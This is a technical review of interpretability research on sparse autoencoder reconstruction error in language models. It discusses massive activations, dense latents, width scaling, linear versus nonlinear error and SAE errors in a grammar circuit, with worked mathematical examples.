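A single direction can distort an SAE. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* examines ten language models in which a few entries of the activation have very large values, often at only a few token positions. Because of these values, the first principal component accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers.

Since FVU is weighted by variance, it says little about the other directions in such a model. Let $w_1$ be the first component's share of the variance. If the SAE reconstructs that component almost perfectly,

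$$\frac{\text{FVU outside the first component}}{\text{total FVU}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w_1} .$$

An SAE for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

Across these models, the first component contained less than 0.3% of the reconstruction error, which is a problem for the simplest version of the dense view. Because training favors high-variance directions, the largest dense directions should contribute very little to the error. Weak dense directions, like the one with values of ±0.7, are more likely to contribute to it.

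A strong dense direction can still increase the error in other directions. In GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents had directions that overlapped with the first component. *Massive Activations* removed this component before training the SAE and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. With 64 active latents in both cases, this reduced the FVU outside the component by 33.9% in Qwen (from 33% to about 22%) and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models.

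When the new SAEs used 63 latents instead of 64 to offset the extra number for the removed component, they kept 99.4% of the gain in Qwen and 68% to 80% in the three other models tested, so most of the gain did not come from that extra number. Ordinary tokens, those without massive activations, accounted for about 84% of the improvement in GPT-2. But apart from Qwen, the improvements were small, and most of the error outside the first component remained.

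A dominant direction also changes the minimum R² for the error vector. In Qwen, nearly all the error lies outside the first component, where the FVU is 0.33. The inequality that sets the minimum also applies to those directions separately, so if the decoder is close to a least-squares fit, the pooled R² must be at least about 0.33. The total FVU is only about 0.0004, so anyone who used it as the minimum would take an R² of 0.33 as evidence of a lot of structure, when ordinary lossy reconstruction could account for the whole score.

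This probably doesn't affect the original regressions much. In Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, which Engels and colleagues used, the FVU outside the first component is typically only 2% to 5% higher than the total. They also dropped the first 200 or so tokens of each passage. In Llama 3.1 8B, dropping just the first token reduces the first component's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. For Gemma Scope 2, the FVU outside the first component is about twice the total, so anyone repeating the regressions there should report both figures.

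### What dense latents represent

Dense structure might be noise or information that the model uses. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied whether dense latents (those active on more than 10% of tokens) reflect the language model's activations or a fault in SAE training.

In one experiment, an SAE was trained on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, and the subspace spanned by its dense latents was then removed from the activations. A new SAE trained on the remaining activations learned almost no dense latents. When a subspace spanned by the same number of ordinary latents was removed instead, dense latents still appeared. This held for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Dense latents therefore depend on particular directions in the activations, at least at this layer. The result may not apply equally to layer 12, because the middle layers have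 fewer dense latents than the last two.

Most of the latents active on more than 30% of tokens came in nearly opposite pairs, as one would expect if the SAE were representing positive and negative values along a line. Sun and colleagues identified functions for some of them:

- In early layers, some track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph. Others separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from the rest of the text.
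- In the last layer, some raise or lower the probability of large groups of tokens that mostly begin with the same letter. Another pair affects how uncertain the model is about the next token.
- In the middle layers, some pairs seem to track which of two ideas in a passage is currently active. The ideas change from one passage to another.

The pairs in the middle layers are the hardest to fit into the usual account of features. One pair distinguished casino facts from a search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from press conferences in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations towards one side of a pair and had another language model judge which side the resulting text matched. For the 11 pairs where this worked best, the judge rated 2% to 5% of cases unclear when given examples from the same passage, and 53% to 80% when given examples from other passages. These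 directions influence the model's output but don't seem to have a fixed meaning that a short label could capture.

*Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, a 2025 workshop abstract, describes dense latents as aligned with the principal directions of variance. Sun and colleagues found only partial support for this. One pair of dense latents reconstructed most of the first principal component, but the others had little overlap with even the first five. A bottleneck that absorbs the top principal components might therefore perform some of the dense latents' functions without representing the same things.

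Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents. They suspect some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse features. The retraining experiment can't rule this out, because removing a subspace also removes the parts of sparse features that lie in it. Dense latents may also span the right subspace without pointing along the directions the model uses. If two dense features vary on every token, rotated versions of them can reconstruct the activation equally well.

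A defender of the absent-features view can reply that a direction tracking sentence position is itself a feature, so an SAE without a latent for it is missing one. This is a reasonable use of the word, but such a direction fits neither part of the model of Engels and colleagues. Sentence position isn't sparse, so it can't be one of the model's features, which are. It also needs only one dimension, whereas the model's dense component doesn't fit in a few.

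On this reply, the disagreement is partly about definitions, but the two kinds of missing feature affect L0 differently. A sparse feature active on one token in 1,000 adds 0.001 to L0. A pair of latents for a direction in use on every token adds 1, as much as 1,000 such sparse features. A wider dictionary can therefore include the rare feature with little increase in L0, while the dense one requires a higher L0 or a linear channel beside the SAE.

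## What happens as the dictionary widens

Widening an SAE while holding its L0 fixed should separate these two kinds of missing structure. Gemma Scope has suitable SAEs for this comparison at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, in seven widths from about 16,000 to about a million latents, each at several L0 values.

Engels and colleagues found that, at a fixed L0, the total FVU falls as the width grows, while the nonlinear FVU stays roughly constant. They found the same at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Nearly all the improvement in these layers therefore comes from lower linear error. In other layers the nonlinear FVU falls somewhat with width, so the finding that it stays roughly constant applies to the middle layers of two models.

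Nobody seems to have checked this result independently. O'Neill and colleagues also trained SAEs at seven widths for Gemma 2 9B, but they raised the target L0 from 20 to about 650 as the width grew, which mixes the effects of width and L0.

### Constant nonlinear error and falling R²

If $c$ is the nonlinear FVU and all variances are pooled, the definitions give

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{c}{\text{FVU}} .$$

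If $c$ is fixed, R² must fall whenever the FVU falls, so the falling R² and the constant nonlinear FVU should count as a single finding. The table compares the fixed-$c$ case, with an illustrative $c$ of 0.10, to an SAE that loses the same fraction of the variance in every direction. For that SAE, R² equals the FVU, so the nonlinear FVU is FVU × (1 − FVU).

| Total FVU | R² if nonlinear FVU stays at 0.10 | Nonlinear FVU if losses are uniform |
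|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.13 |

The measured nonlinear FVU stays constant over this range, whereas it would fall by about a third if losses were uniform across directions. Widening the SAE must therefore improve reconstruction most in directions that it previously reconstructed badly.

Suppose the SAE leaves a fraction $u$ of one direction's variance unexplained, with errors unrelated to the other directions. The nonlinear part of the error is then $u(1-u)$ of that direction's variance, which is 16% when $u$ is 0.8, 25% when $u$ is 0.5 and 16% again when $u$ is 0.2. So as the SAE learns a direction, the nonlinear error from it first rises and then falls. The total nonlinear error can stay level as the dictionary widens if newly learned directions add about as much as better-learned ones remove.

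Ordinary compression can produce exactly this balance, as the optimal code for Gaussian data shows. Suppose the directions have variances proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the code covers the first $J$ of them. It leaves an error of $1/J$ in each, so $u_j = j/J$, and the nonlinear error is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{1}{J}\Big(1-\frac{j}{J}\Big) = \frac{J-1}{2J} \approx \frac12$$

for any large $J$. With 3,584 directions, as in Gemma 2 9B, the results are:

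| Directions encoded | Total FVU | Nonlinear FVU | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.34 | 0.057 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.26 | 0.057 | 0.78 |
| 2,000 | 0.18 | 0.057 | 0.68 |

This calculation doesn't come from the published work. Its R² values are too high to describe layer 20, where the SAE with an FVU of about 0.31 has an R² near 0.5. If the variances fell faster than $1/j$, the nonlinear FVU would decrease as the code improved. Even so, the example has no features and no encoder errors, yet its nonlinear FVU stays constant while the total error nearly halves.

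### Predictions of the three views

If lossy reconstruction explains most of the predictability, a wider SAE is just a finer code. With 64 times as many latents to choose from, each active latent can convey up to six more bits. Total error should fall, and the minimum R² with it. Whether the nonlinear FVU also falls depends on the variances. Unlike other explanations, this one predicts that repeating the Gaussian control experiment at each width would give the same curves.

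The absent-features view explains why the linear error shrinks as the SAE widens, but it doesn't by itself explain why the nonlinear error stays about the same. To account for that, Engels and colleagues suggest that the dense component and the introduced error are both mostly constant as the width grows.

The introduced error may not stay constant as the dictionary widens. A fixed L0 keeps the number of active latents the same, which limits the error from wrong strengths. But the SAE may also learn features that the L0 limit prevents it from using. Suppose a token has 100 features, and an SAE with an L0 of 60 has latents for 80 of them. It drops 20 learned features, and another 20 have no latent. A wider SAE with latents for 95 drops 35, and only 5 have no latent. Its total error can still be smaller, because its active latents represent the strongest 60 of 95 features instead of the strongest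 60 of 80. By the definitions of the three-part model, though, its introduced error now covers more features. The explanation therefore requires that the dropped features be weak or that their errors remain linearly predictable.

The dense view predicts that some linear error will remain at any width, and that its principal components should point in much the same directions at 16,000 latents as at a million. If the error instead came from features missing from the dictionary, those features should drop out of the components one after another as the dictionary widens. Comparing the components would take little work with existing SAEs.

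### Extending the curves to infinite width

To estimate how much linear error would remain as the dictionary widens, Engels and colleagues fitted two curves to results from the layer 20 SAEs with an L0 near 60. They fitted the total FVU with a power law plus a constant, the same form as the error floor first reported for GPT-4, and the nonlinear FVU with a horizontal line. The constant in the power law lies above the horizontal line, so they concluded that linear error is present even at very large widths. In their model, no features are absent at those widths, which leaves the dense component as the cause of the remaining linear error.

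Part of that gap would appear without any dense component. The minimum R² requires $c \le \text{FVU}(1-\text{FVU})$, and for an FVU below one half this means

$$\text{FVU} \;\ge\; \frac{1-\sqrt{1-4c}}{2} .$$

With a total FVU of about 0.31 and an R² near 0.5, $c$, the nonlinear error's share of the activations' variance, is about 0.155. If $c$ stays constant as the dictionary widens, total FVU can never fall below about 0.19, and linear error must make up at least 0.04 of the variance at every width. Only a gap larger than 0.04 between total FVU and $c$ would need another explanation.

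The size of the gap also depends on a fit to very few points. With one SAE at each of seven widths, the data have to determine the power law's scale, its exponent and the constant. Two invented curves show how little such data can settle. One has a floor at 0.20, and the other is a pure power law that goes to zero. Both agree at the two ends of the measured range:

| Latents | FVU with a floor of 0.20 | FVU with no floor |
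|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.310 | 0.310 |
| 131,072 | 0.259 | 0.268 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.232 | 0.232 |
| 67 million | 0.209 | 0.173 |

The curves differ by at most about 3.5% within the measured range. At 67 million latents, the first has nearly levelled off, while the second is below 0.19, the lowest value possible with a constant $c$ of 0.155. If the second curve were right, the nonlinear FVU would have to start falling beyond the measured range.

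Differences in L0 could easily hide a gap of 3.5%. Engels and colleagues chose the SAE closest to an L0 of 60 at each width. The SAEs they name at this layer include one with 16,000 latents and an L0 of about 68, and one with 131,000 latents and an L0 of 62. If both are on the curve, the narrower SAE has about 10% more active latents, which lowers its error and makes the benefit of width look too small. In Anthropic's preliminary runs, normalised error rose by roughly 6% for each 10% cut in L0 between about 82 and 33, which gives a rough idea of the effect. Those SAEs were of an older type, so the figure for Gemma Scope may differ.

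The published contour plots of R² and nonlinear FVU interpolate linearly between SAEs on a sparse grid, so their smooth contours don't reflect measurements at every point and don't add to the evidence here.

Approximate constancy up to a million latents is therefore fairly well supported at layer 20. The claim that linear error persists at any width depends on an assumption about SAEs that nobody has trained.

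### Predicting a large SAE's error from a small one

The averages could hide large changes on individual tokens, so Engels and colleagues also compared SAEs token by token. They took pairs of layer 20 SAEs with an L0 near 60 and multiplied the smaller one's squared error by the single number that best predicted the larger one's squared error. The R² was high for all pairs, though lower when the widths were further apart. This means that large SAEs mostly reconstruct the same tokens badly as small ones do.

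One practical use is identifying difficult tokens before training a large SAE. Finding the best multiplier requires the large SAE, but ranking the tokens doesn't, because multiplying every prediction by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged.

The result partly follows from how well linear probes predict the squared SAE error. Suppose the probes for two SAEs each have an R² of 0.90 and agree up to scale, but their prediction errors are uncorrelated. The two squared SAE errors then have a correlation of 0.90, so predicting one from the other already gives an R² of 0.81. The comparison therefore mainly shows that the probes for different widths point in similar directions.

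Engels and colleagues plotted the linear and nonlinear errors separately for a sample of 100 tokens from the Pile. As the SAEs widened, the linear error shrank, while the nonlinear error kept roughly the same norm on each token. This rules out the possibility that the average nonlinear error stays constant because the error grows on some tokens and shrinks on others.

Their explanation is that the dense component and the introduced error change little with width on any given token. At 16,000 latents and above, these components already make up much of the error, so a larger SAE has mostly the same error, slightly reduced. If that is right, knowing how much of the small SAE's error is nonlinear should improve predictions of the larger SAE's error. Suppose two tokens both have a squared error of 100 in the small SAE, but 60 of it is nonlinear for the first token and 40 for the second. If widening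 the SAE halves the linear part and leaves the rest unchanged, the errors become 80 and 70, a difference that can't be predicted from the original totals alone.

Adding the squared norm of the nonlinear error to the regression reduced the unexplained variance by up to 5%. If the first regression left 10% of the variance unexplained, for instance, the second would leave 9.5% at best. With so many training tokens, one extra coefficient wouldn't gain that much by chance. The gain may be small because tokens with large linear errors usually have large nonlinear ones too, so the added norm provides little new information.

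A simpler explanation for the similar errors across widths is that some tokens may contain more information than others, so any SAE with about 60 active latents reconstructs them badly. The SAEs' errors could then point in completely different directions, which these comparisons would miss because they use only the size of the error. The cosine similarity between two SAEs' nonlinear errors on the same token would measure this directly. A high value would suggest that both SAEs miss the same structure in the activation, and a value near zero would suggest that they miss different structure.

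### Feature manifolds and slow learning

Error that looks level over a 64-fold increase in width might be permanent, or might be falling too slowly to notice. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, show how the slow decline could happen. A feature manifold is a multidimensional feature whose values form a shape, such as a circle for a cyclic concept. An SAE can approximate the circle with four latents, or tile it more finely with dozens, each active on a short arc. Latents used for tiling are not available for rare features.

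They treat training as a choice of how many latents $n_i$ to give each feature. If feature $i$ is present on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens and has loss $L_i(n_i)$ when present, training minimises

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i n_i = N .$$

They assume that frequencies follow $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that every feature's loss follows $n_i^{-\beta}$. They also assume that features occupy perpendicular subspaces and that each latent serves only one feature, which real SAEs violate.

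If $\alpha<\beta$, most new latents go to new features, the number of features discovered grows in proportion to $N$, and the loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. If $\beta<\alpha$, latents accumulate on common manifolds, the loss falls only as $N^{-\beta}$, and the number of discovered features grows as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. In a simulation of this effect where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features.

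The case with $\beta<\alpha$ can produce results much like those at layer 20. Michaud and colleagues' derivation also gives the loss from undiscovered features, which falls as $N^{-\alpha(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.05$, widening the SAE 64-fold leaves 23% of that loss but 81% of the loss on manifolds. Undiscovered features could account for much of the linear error. The error from tiling is mostly nonlinear, at least for an evenly tiled circle, where the SAE loses the same fraction of the variance in every direction. With eight latents on the circle, the FVU is 5%, so a linear map predicts only 5% of the error.

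Michaud and colleagues don't split the loss into linear and nonlinear parts, and their loss includes the sparsity penalty, so this is only a rough comparison. It does show that a "roughly constant" error is compatible with slow learning. With a $\beta$ of 0.05, a nonlinear FVU of 0.155 would fall to about 0.126 over the range of widths in Gemma Scope. The modest declines in other layers might be the same process at a faster rate. But with a $\beta$ of 0.05, halving the loss takes a million-fold increase in width, which is hardly better in practice than a permanent floor.

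When $\alpha<\beta$, by contrast, both kinds of loss fall as $N^{-\alpha}$, so the predictable share of the error would stay about the same as the SAE widened. The measured R² falls instead.

It is not known which case applies to real SAEs. The value of 0.05 for $\beta$ comes from SAEs trained on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, which could absorb at least 10,000 latents before the loss levelled off. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as the strength of a real feature probably does, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension. The SAEs had learned a pair of opposite latents for each axis, and finer tiling did not reduce the loss further. Michaud and colleagues consider this the strongest argument against the idea that manifolds absorb most of the latents.

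Their evidence on $\alpha$ is less clear than they suggest. They ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they fire, and found that frequency falls as rank to the power −0.74 in one and −0.57 in the other. They take this to imply an $\alpha$ of 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their model is $1+\alpha$, so the slopes imply an $\alpha$ of about −0.3 to −0.4. Taken literally, that means new latents go to new features, but the model requires a positive $\alpha$. The measurement also covers only ranks from 100 to 10,000, so the rarest features could follow a steeper slope.

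They also looked for tiling at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, one of the two layers where the nonlinear FVU is constant. Latents that tile a circle finely should have neighbours pointing in nearly the same direction. In some of the SAEs, only 10 to 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97, and in the one SAE they examined closely, all those neighbours were dead (they never fired on over 250 million tokens). This is good evidence against dense tiling of circles at that layer, but latents that tile a higher-dimensional manifold could be much further apart.

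### Curvature, layer depth and training length

*The Geometric Wall* fits scaling curves to all 844 SAEs in Gemma Scope, across the 68 layers of the two Gemma models. In these fits, extra width helps least in some of the middle layers and in the final ones. It helps more about five-sixths of the way through the model, where the exponent is within about 0.03 of the 0.181 fitted for GPT-4 at a similar depth. So Engels and colleagues found the constant nonlinear FVU in a part of the network where adding latents helps relatively little.

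The study relates the exponent to two measures of the activations' shape. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which activations vary locally, and curvature measures how far they depart from a flat surface. In the 9B model, curvature alone accounts for 93% of the variation in the exponent across layers, and 87% when predicting layers left out of the fit. These measures also predict blocks of unseen layers better than depth does, so they probably reflect more than a layer's position in the network.

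In real models, intrinsic dimension and curvature rise and fall together, so the study trained TopK SAEs on 150 artificial manifolds that varied them independently. Intrinsic dimension mostly determined how fast the error fell with width, while curvature better predicted the error left at the largest width. The SAEs reconstructed exactly flat manifolds almost perfectly.

Curved features could therefore cause a plateau in total error, even without a dense component or rare concepts that lack latents. The results on flat manifolds don't rule out the dense view, however, because those manifolds had at most 16 dimensions and the SAEs had 32 active latents, enough for one along every axis.

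The study also doesn't show whether curvature affects the linear or nonlinear part of the error, because it measures only the total. Suppose activations lie on the curve $(t, t^2)$ and the SAE reconstructs only the first entry. The error is $(0, t^2)$, which a linear map predicts exactly by copying the second entry of the activation. If the SAE instead covers the curve with many short straight pieces, the remaining error changes direction within each piece, and a linear map misses most of it. Widening an SAE on curved features might therefore replace linear error with a smaller amount of nonlinear error.

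Six layers have enough widths to fit an error floor, including the two where the nonlinear FVU is constant. Within each model, the layers with higher dimension and curvature have higher fitted floors. With three layers per model, randomly ordered floors would match the order of a given measure in both models one time in 36, so this is only suggestive. The fitting procedure also discards points where the loss rises with width or where the improvement speeds up. Discarding points where the improvement speeds up makes the remaining curves more likely to flatten, which favours finding a floor. *The Geometric Wall* does not claim that the floor persists at infinite width.

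Training length is another possible reason for a plateau, since the Gemma Scope SAEs had different training budgets at different widths. At an L0 of 60, the average latent in a 16,384-latent SAE fires on one token in 273. In an SAE with a million latents, the average latent fires on about one token in 17,500, so it gets far fewer examples from the same amount of training data. Poorly trained latents would have wrong directions and strengths, and that error could cancel an improvement from the extra width.

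Holding L0 fixed doesn't remove this problem. Anthropic reported cases in which training twice as long with half as many latents changed the squared error by less than 1% but lowered the L0 by 30%. Two SAEs with the same L0 can therefore differ in how close they are to the best dictionary of their width. To tell slow learning from a real floor, one would have to train SAEs of several widths at layer 20 until longer training no longer helped, match their L0 closely, and repeat the regression.

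## Whether the predictable and unpredictable parts differ in kind

Engels and colleagues think that the linear error is mostly absent features and the dense component, while the nonlinear error is mostly introduced error, which the SAE makes on features it has already learned. If so, widening the SAE would remove absent features from the error but leave the introduced error, so the nonlinear error would hardly shrink.

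### How an SAE could introduce error

The best case for this claim starts with the encoder's simplicity. Because features overlap, each latent's score also picks up activity from other features, and the encoder has no later step to correct for this. So whether it drops a feature on a given token depends on which other features are present. A weighted sum of the activation's entries describes such a rule badly, so much of the resulting error should be nonlinear. A wider dictionary gives the encoder even more overlapping directions to choose from.

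The directions in the dictionary can be wrong as well. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), which studies SAEs trained at an unsuitable L0, reports that simple correlations between features are enough to make an SAE learn incorrect features, even if every true feature is linear. Its experiments on language models cover BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs at a few layers. This result is a reason, independent of any regression, to expect introduced error. But that error need not be in the nonlinear part. In the earlier example of dogs and labradors, the SAE learned a wrong direction and a linear map still predicted the whole error.

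Engels and colleagues have made the claim less prominent. In an earlier version of their paper, introduced error is part of the main argument, and they argue in the conclusion that it exists separately from the dense component, though they leave the size of each uncertain. In the current version, they move introduced error to an appendix, which they describe as unnecessary for understanding the experiments. In the main text, they now say only that nonlinear error seems to contain a smaller proportion of features the SAE has yet to learn. Their journal abstract also lists better prediction of a larger SAE's errors as evidence that nonlinear error is different, but the current abstract omits this.

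### Predicting the size of each part

A linear probe predicts the squared norm of a vector well if the vector is a sum of sparse, non-negative features. So Engels and colleagues ran the probe on the activation, the reconstruction, the whole error, the linear error and the nonlinear error. They used 329 SAEs, including all of Llama Scope, the Gemma Scope SAEs at the two main layers, and those with an L0 closest to 60 at the other Gemma layers. The probe predicts the squared norm of the activation almost perfectly, but does notably worse on the nonlinear error than on the other vectors. An earlier version of the test used only layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and gave the same result, so the difference isn't limited to that layer.

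A small example shows why introduced error could cause this. Suppose two perpendicular features have strengths of 3 and 1 when present, and each appears independently on a tenth of tokens. If the SAE has no latent for the weaker feature, its squared error is 1 whenever that feature is present and 0 otherwise, which a linear probe predicts perfectly. If the SAE has both latents but can use only one at a time, it drops the weaker feature only when both are present. A weighted sum is poor at detecting when both are present, so the R² for the squared norm is only about 0.18. After subtracting the linear error, the R² for the squared norm of the remainder is still only about 0.22.

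The low score fits introduced error well, but symmetric noise would also score low, and so might what remains of a curved feature after an SAE has approximated it with straight pieces.

The linear error's high score is less informative, because it follows almost automatically from the score for the activation. If the activation is $\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$, then apart from a constant the linear error is

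$$\mathbf{B}\mathbf{x} = \sum_i w_i\,(\mathbf{B}\mathbf{d}_i).$$

This has the same sparse, non-negative feature strengths as the activation, but the features point in new directions. Unless those directions overlap a lot, the probe should do well whether or not the dictionary has latents for the features. The test is therefore decent evidence that nonlinear error contains relatively few whole features, but it can't show that linear error consists of features the dictionary lacks.

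### Training new SAEs on each part

If linear error contains more real features than nonlinear error, an SAE should find it easier to learn. Engels and colleagues tested this by training a new SAE on each part of the error from the 16,000-latent SAE at layer 20. The two parts are about equal in norm, so the comparison is fair in that respect. They trained each new SAE until it converged, after about 100 million tokens.

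| | Linear error | Nonlinear error |
|---|---|---|
| FVU of the new SAE | about 0.54 | about 0.59 |
| Interpretability of its latents | about 5 points higher | |

The interpretability test used Llama 3.1 70B to write a description of each latent from text that activated it, then to predict from the description alone whether the latent would fire on other text. It covered 1,000 random latents from each SAE, with seven examples from each tenth of a latent's activation range and 50 examples on which the latent was inactive. On average, the predictions were more accurate for latents from the linear error than for those from the nonlinear error at all activation strengths.

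Sampling error can't explain a 5-point gap in interpretability. If scores varied by 20 points from latent to latent, picking another 1,000 latents from each SAE would typically change the difference by only about 1 point. But the comparison uses only one SAE for each part, so the confidence intervals don't cover differences between training runs. Both parts also come from the error of a single SAE at one layer.

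The gap in FVU is harder to interpret because it also depends on how each part's variance is spread across directions. A small difference in spread can produce the whole gap, even in Gaussian data with no features. Suppose an optimal code leaves an FVU of 0.59 when two directions have variances of 2.5 each. With the same amount of information, it leaves an FVU of 0.54 when the variances are 3.5 and 1.5. The linear error could easily be more concentrated than the nonlinear error. In the earlier Gaussian example with variances of 4 and 1, the linear error has four times as much variance in one direction as in the other, compared with 2.4 times for the nonlinear error.

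Other complications could make the measured gap too small. Engels and colleagues point out that the linear error also contains the dense component, which a sparse code may find hard to learn. The nonlinear error contains some sparse structure that the dictionary already has, because the SAE's output, a sum of about 60 dictionary directions, is subtracted in computing it. A new SAE could learn those directions with their signs reversed, and the resulting latents might be as easy to describe as the originals.

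The new SAEs explained 46% of the linear error and 41% of the nonlinear error. This 5-point gap can therefore support the claim that the two parts differ somewhat. It is too small to show that one is mostly features and the other mostly mistakes, especially since the SAEs explained so much of both. Training SAEs on Gaussian vectors with the covariance of each part would show how much of the gap is due to differences in how variance is spread across directions.

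### Restoring each part to the model

Engels and colleagues also tested whether the two parts affect the language model differently. They replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction plus either the linear or the nonlinear error, then measured how much this reduced the increase in next-token loss caused by using the reconstruction alone. They compared the recovery with two estimates based on the size of the restored part, one using its average length and the other using the share of the missing variance it restores.

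Both parts recovered roughly what these estimates predicted, though the linear error may have recovered slightly more. The agreement is loose because the estimates can differ widely. For example, if two uncorrelated parts are the same size, each is about 71% as long as the whole error but restores only 50% of the missing variance.

Restoring the nonlinear error has an odd consequence. Since that error is the best linear approximation to the SAE's output, $\mathbf{M}\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{m}$, minus the output itself, adding it to the reconstruction gives

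$$\text{Sae}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{e}_{\text{nonlinear}} = \mathbf{M}\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{m} .$$

The reconstruction cancels out, and the model receives a linear function of its activation. That function weakens the directions the SAE reconstructs badly but does not select latents. The recovered loss therefore shows that this weakening does less damage than the SAE. It does not necessarily mean that the nonlinear error contains any information of its own.

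The result counts against one version of the introduced-error account. Gurnee's 2024 post *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* reported that SAE errors do more harm than random changes of the same length. A commenter suggested that if an SAE has the right directions but gives them slightly wrong strengths, its errors lie along the directions to which the model is most sensitive. Nonlinear error of this kind should do more harm than other error of the same size, but Engels and colleagues found no sign of that.

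### Attempts to shrink the nonlinear error

If the encoder's mistakes cause the nonlinear error, a better encoder should reduce it without any change to the dictionary. Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, which chooses latents one at a time. At each step, it adds the latent that best matches the part of the activation not yet reconstructed, then adjusts the strengths of the chosen latents.

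For example, let two latents have the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and let the activation be twice the first plus the second, or (2.6, 0.8). An encoder that simply uses dot products as strengths gives 2.6 and 2.2 instead of 2 and 1, because each score includes some of the other feature. The error has a length of about 1.63. Gradient pursuit also starts with 2.6 for the first latent, but then only (0, 0.8) remains, so it gives the second a strength of 0.64. The error's length falls to 0.48. (A trained encoder would do better than plain dot products, so there is less room for improvement in practice.)

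Engels and colleagues used gradient pursuit on the layer 20 dictionaries with an L0 near 60, allowing each token as many active latents as the original encoder used. Total FVU fell by 3–5%, while the nonlinear FVU stayed almost the same. They concluded that most of the improvement came from reducing the linear error.

The strength of this evidence depends on whether the percentages are relative or percentage points. If they are relative, a 4% cut lowers the 16,000-latent SAE's FVU of about 0.31 by only about 0.012. If the linear and nonlinear errors had both shrunk by 4%, the nonlinear FVU would have fallen from roughly 0.155 to 0.149, which one could easily describe as almost constant. If they are percentage points, nearly the whole reduction came from the linear error, and the evidence is much stronger.

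Either way, this is some evidence against the idea that bad encoding causes most of the nonlinear error. It doesn't rule the idea out, because gradient pursuit is still greedy and can't correct wrong directions in the dictionary. But even a perfect encoder would leave nonlinear error if it were limited to a small L0. In the earlier example with eight activations, TopK with $k=1$ makes the best possible choice every time, yet nine tenths of its error is nonlinear and so counts as introduced error. The nonlinear FVU falls when L0 rises, as one would expect if the limit on active latents causes much of it.

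The other attempt used information from elsewhere in the network. In Gemma 2, the activation after layer 20 is the sum of the activation after layer 19 and the outputs of layer 20's attention and feed-forward parts, with some rescaling. Gemma Scope has SAEs for all of these. Engels and colleagues regressed the error at layer 20 on the outputs of those SAEs, each with about 16,000 latents. The regressions predicted 4–14% of the nonlinear error and 6–10% of the total error, depending on the component.

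Researchers who trace computations through several SAEs could use this to reduce the unexplained terms in their diagrams, though it wouldn't improve the SAEs themselves. The reduction may arise because SAEs at neighbouring layers receive similar activations and drop similar latents, so one SAE's output contains some information about another's thresholds.

The activation at layer 20 linearly predicts about half of the layer 20 SAE's total error, but the earlier reconstructions predict no more than a tenth of it. Most of what this SAE leaves out is apparently missing from those reconstructions too.

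The earlier components predict much less of the nonlinear error than the 50% that the layer 20 SAE's own output predicts, partly by definition. A simple case shows how much the definition can explain. Suppose the SAE loses a fraction $u$ of the variance in every direction and its error is uncorrelated with its reconstruction. With averages subtracted, the nonlinear error is

$$(1-u)\,\mathbf{e} - u\,\hat{\mathbf{x}} ,$$

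and a regression on $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ predicts exactly a fraction $u$ of its variance. A score of 50% therefore needs no other explanation if the SAE loses about half the variance in the directions where its nonlinear error lies.

### SAE errors in a grammar circuit

All these tests average over general text. In *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied what the error does in one task. After a phrase such as "The girls that the assistants hate", Gemma 2 2B has to choose a verb that agrees with "girls", not with the nearer noun. The researchers used sparse feature circuits, a method that treats the model as a network of SAE latents and identifies the ones that affect the answer. The SAE error at each layer is a single "error node" in this network.

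They scored a set of nodes $C$ by its faithfulness:

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)} .$$

Here $m$ is how strongly the model prefers the correct verb form, $M$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node replaced by its average value. For $C$, only the nodes outside it are replaced this way. A score of 1 means $C$ does as well as the full model. If the model barely prefers the correct verb, the denominator can be close to zero and the score meaningless, so only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts with a clear preference were kept. Dropping the others lowered the faithfulness of one circuit with about a thousand nodes from 0.833 to 0.526. On the prompts that were kept, this circuit worked well about half the time and failed almost completely otherwise.

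The researchers replaced the error nodes at the last token with their averages in every layer but the final two, which reduced faithfulness to 0.13. They then restored about 25 later latents, in layers 18 and 19, to their original values, and faithfulness rose to roughly 0.75–0.85. When they instead set the errors to zero and restored 100 latents, faithfulness reached 1. They summarize these results by saying that removing the errors completely destroys performance and restoring the latents completely repairs it, which is somewhat stronger than what the main experiment found.

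Kutsyk and colleagues think the errors may contain features that the model builds up across layers, which they call cross-layer superposition. Several layers would each contribute part of a feature such as "plural subject". An SAE could detect the finished feature at layer 18, but the unfinished versions would end up in its error. The team tried to test this with a crosscoder, an SAE variant that learns one dictionary for several layers, but too many of its latents never activated.

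The restoration result is consistent with this, but also with many other explanations, because restoring the later latents puts back the information about the subject whatever form it took earlier. The result does show that much of the errors' influence on the verb passes through those latents, though the researchers accept that there may be other paths.

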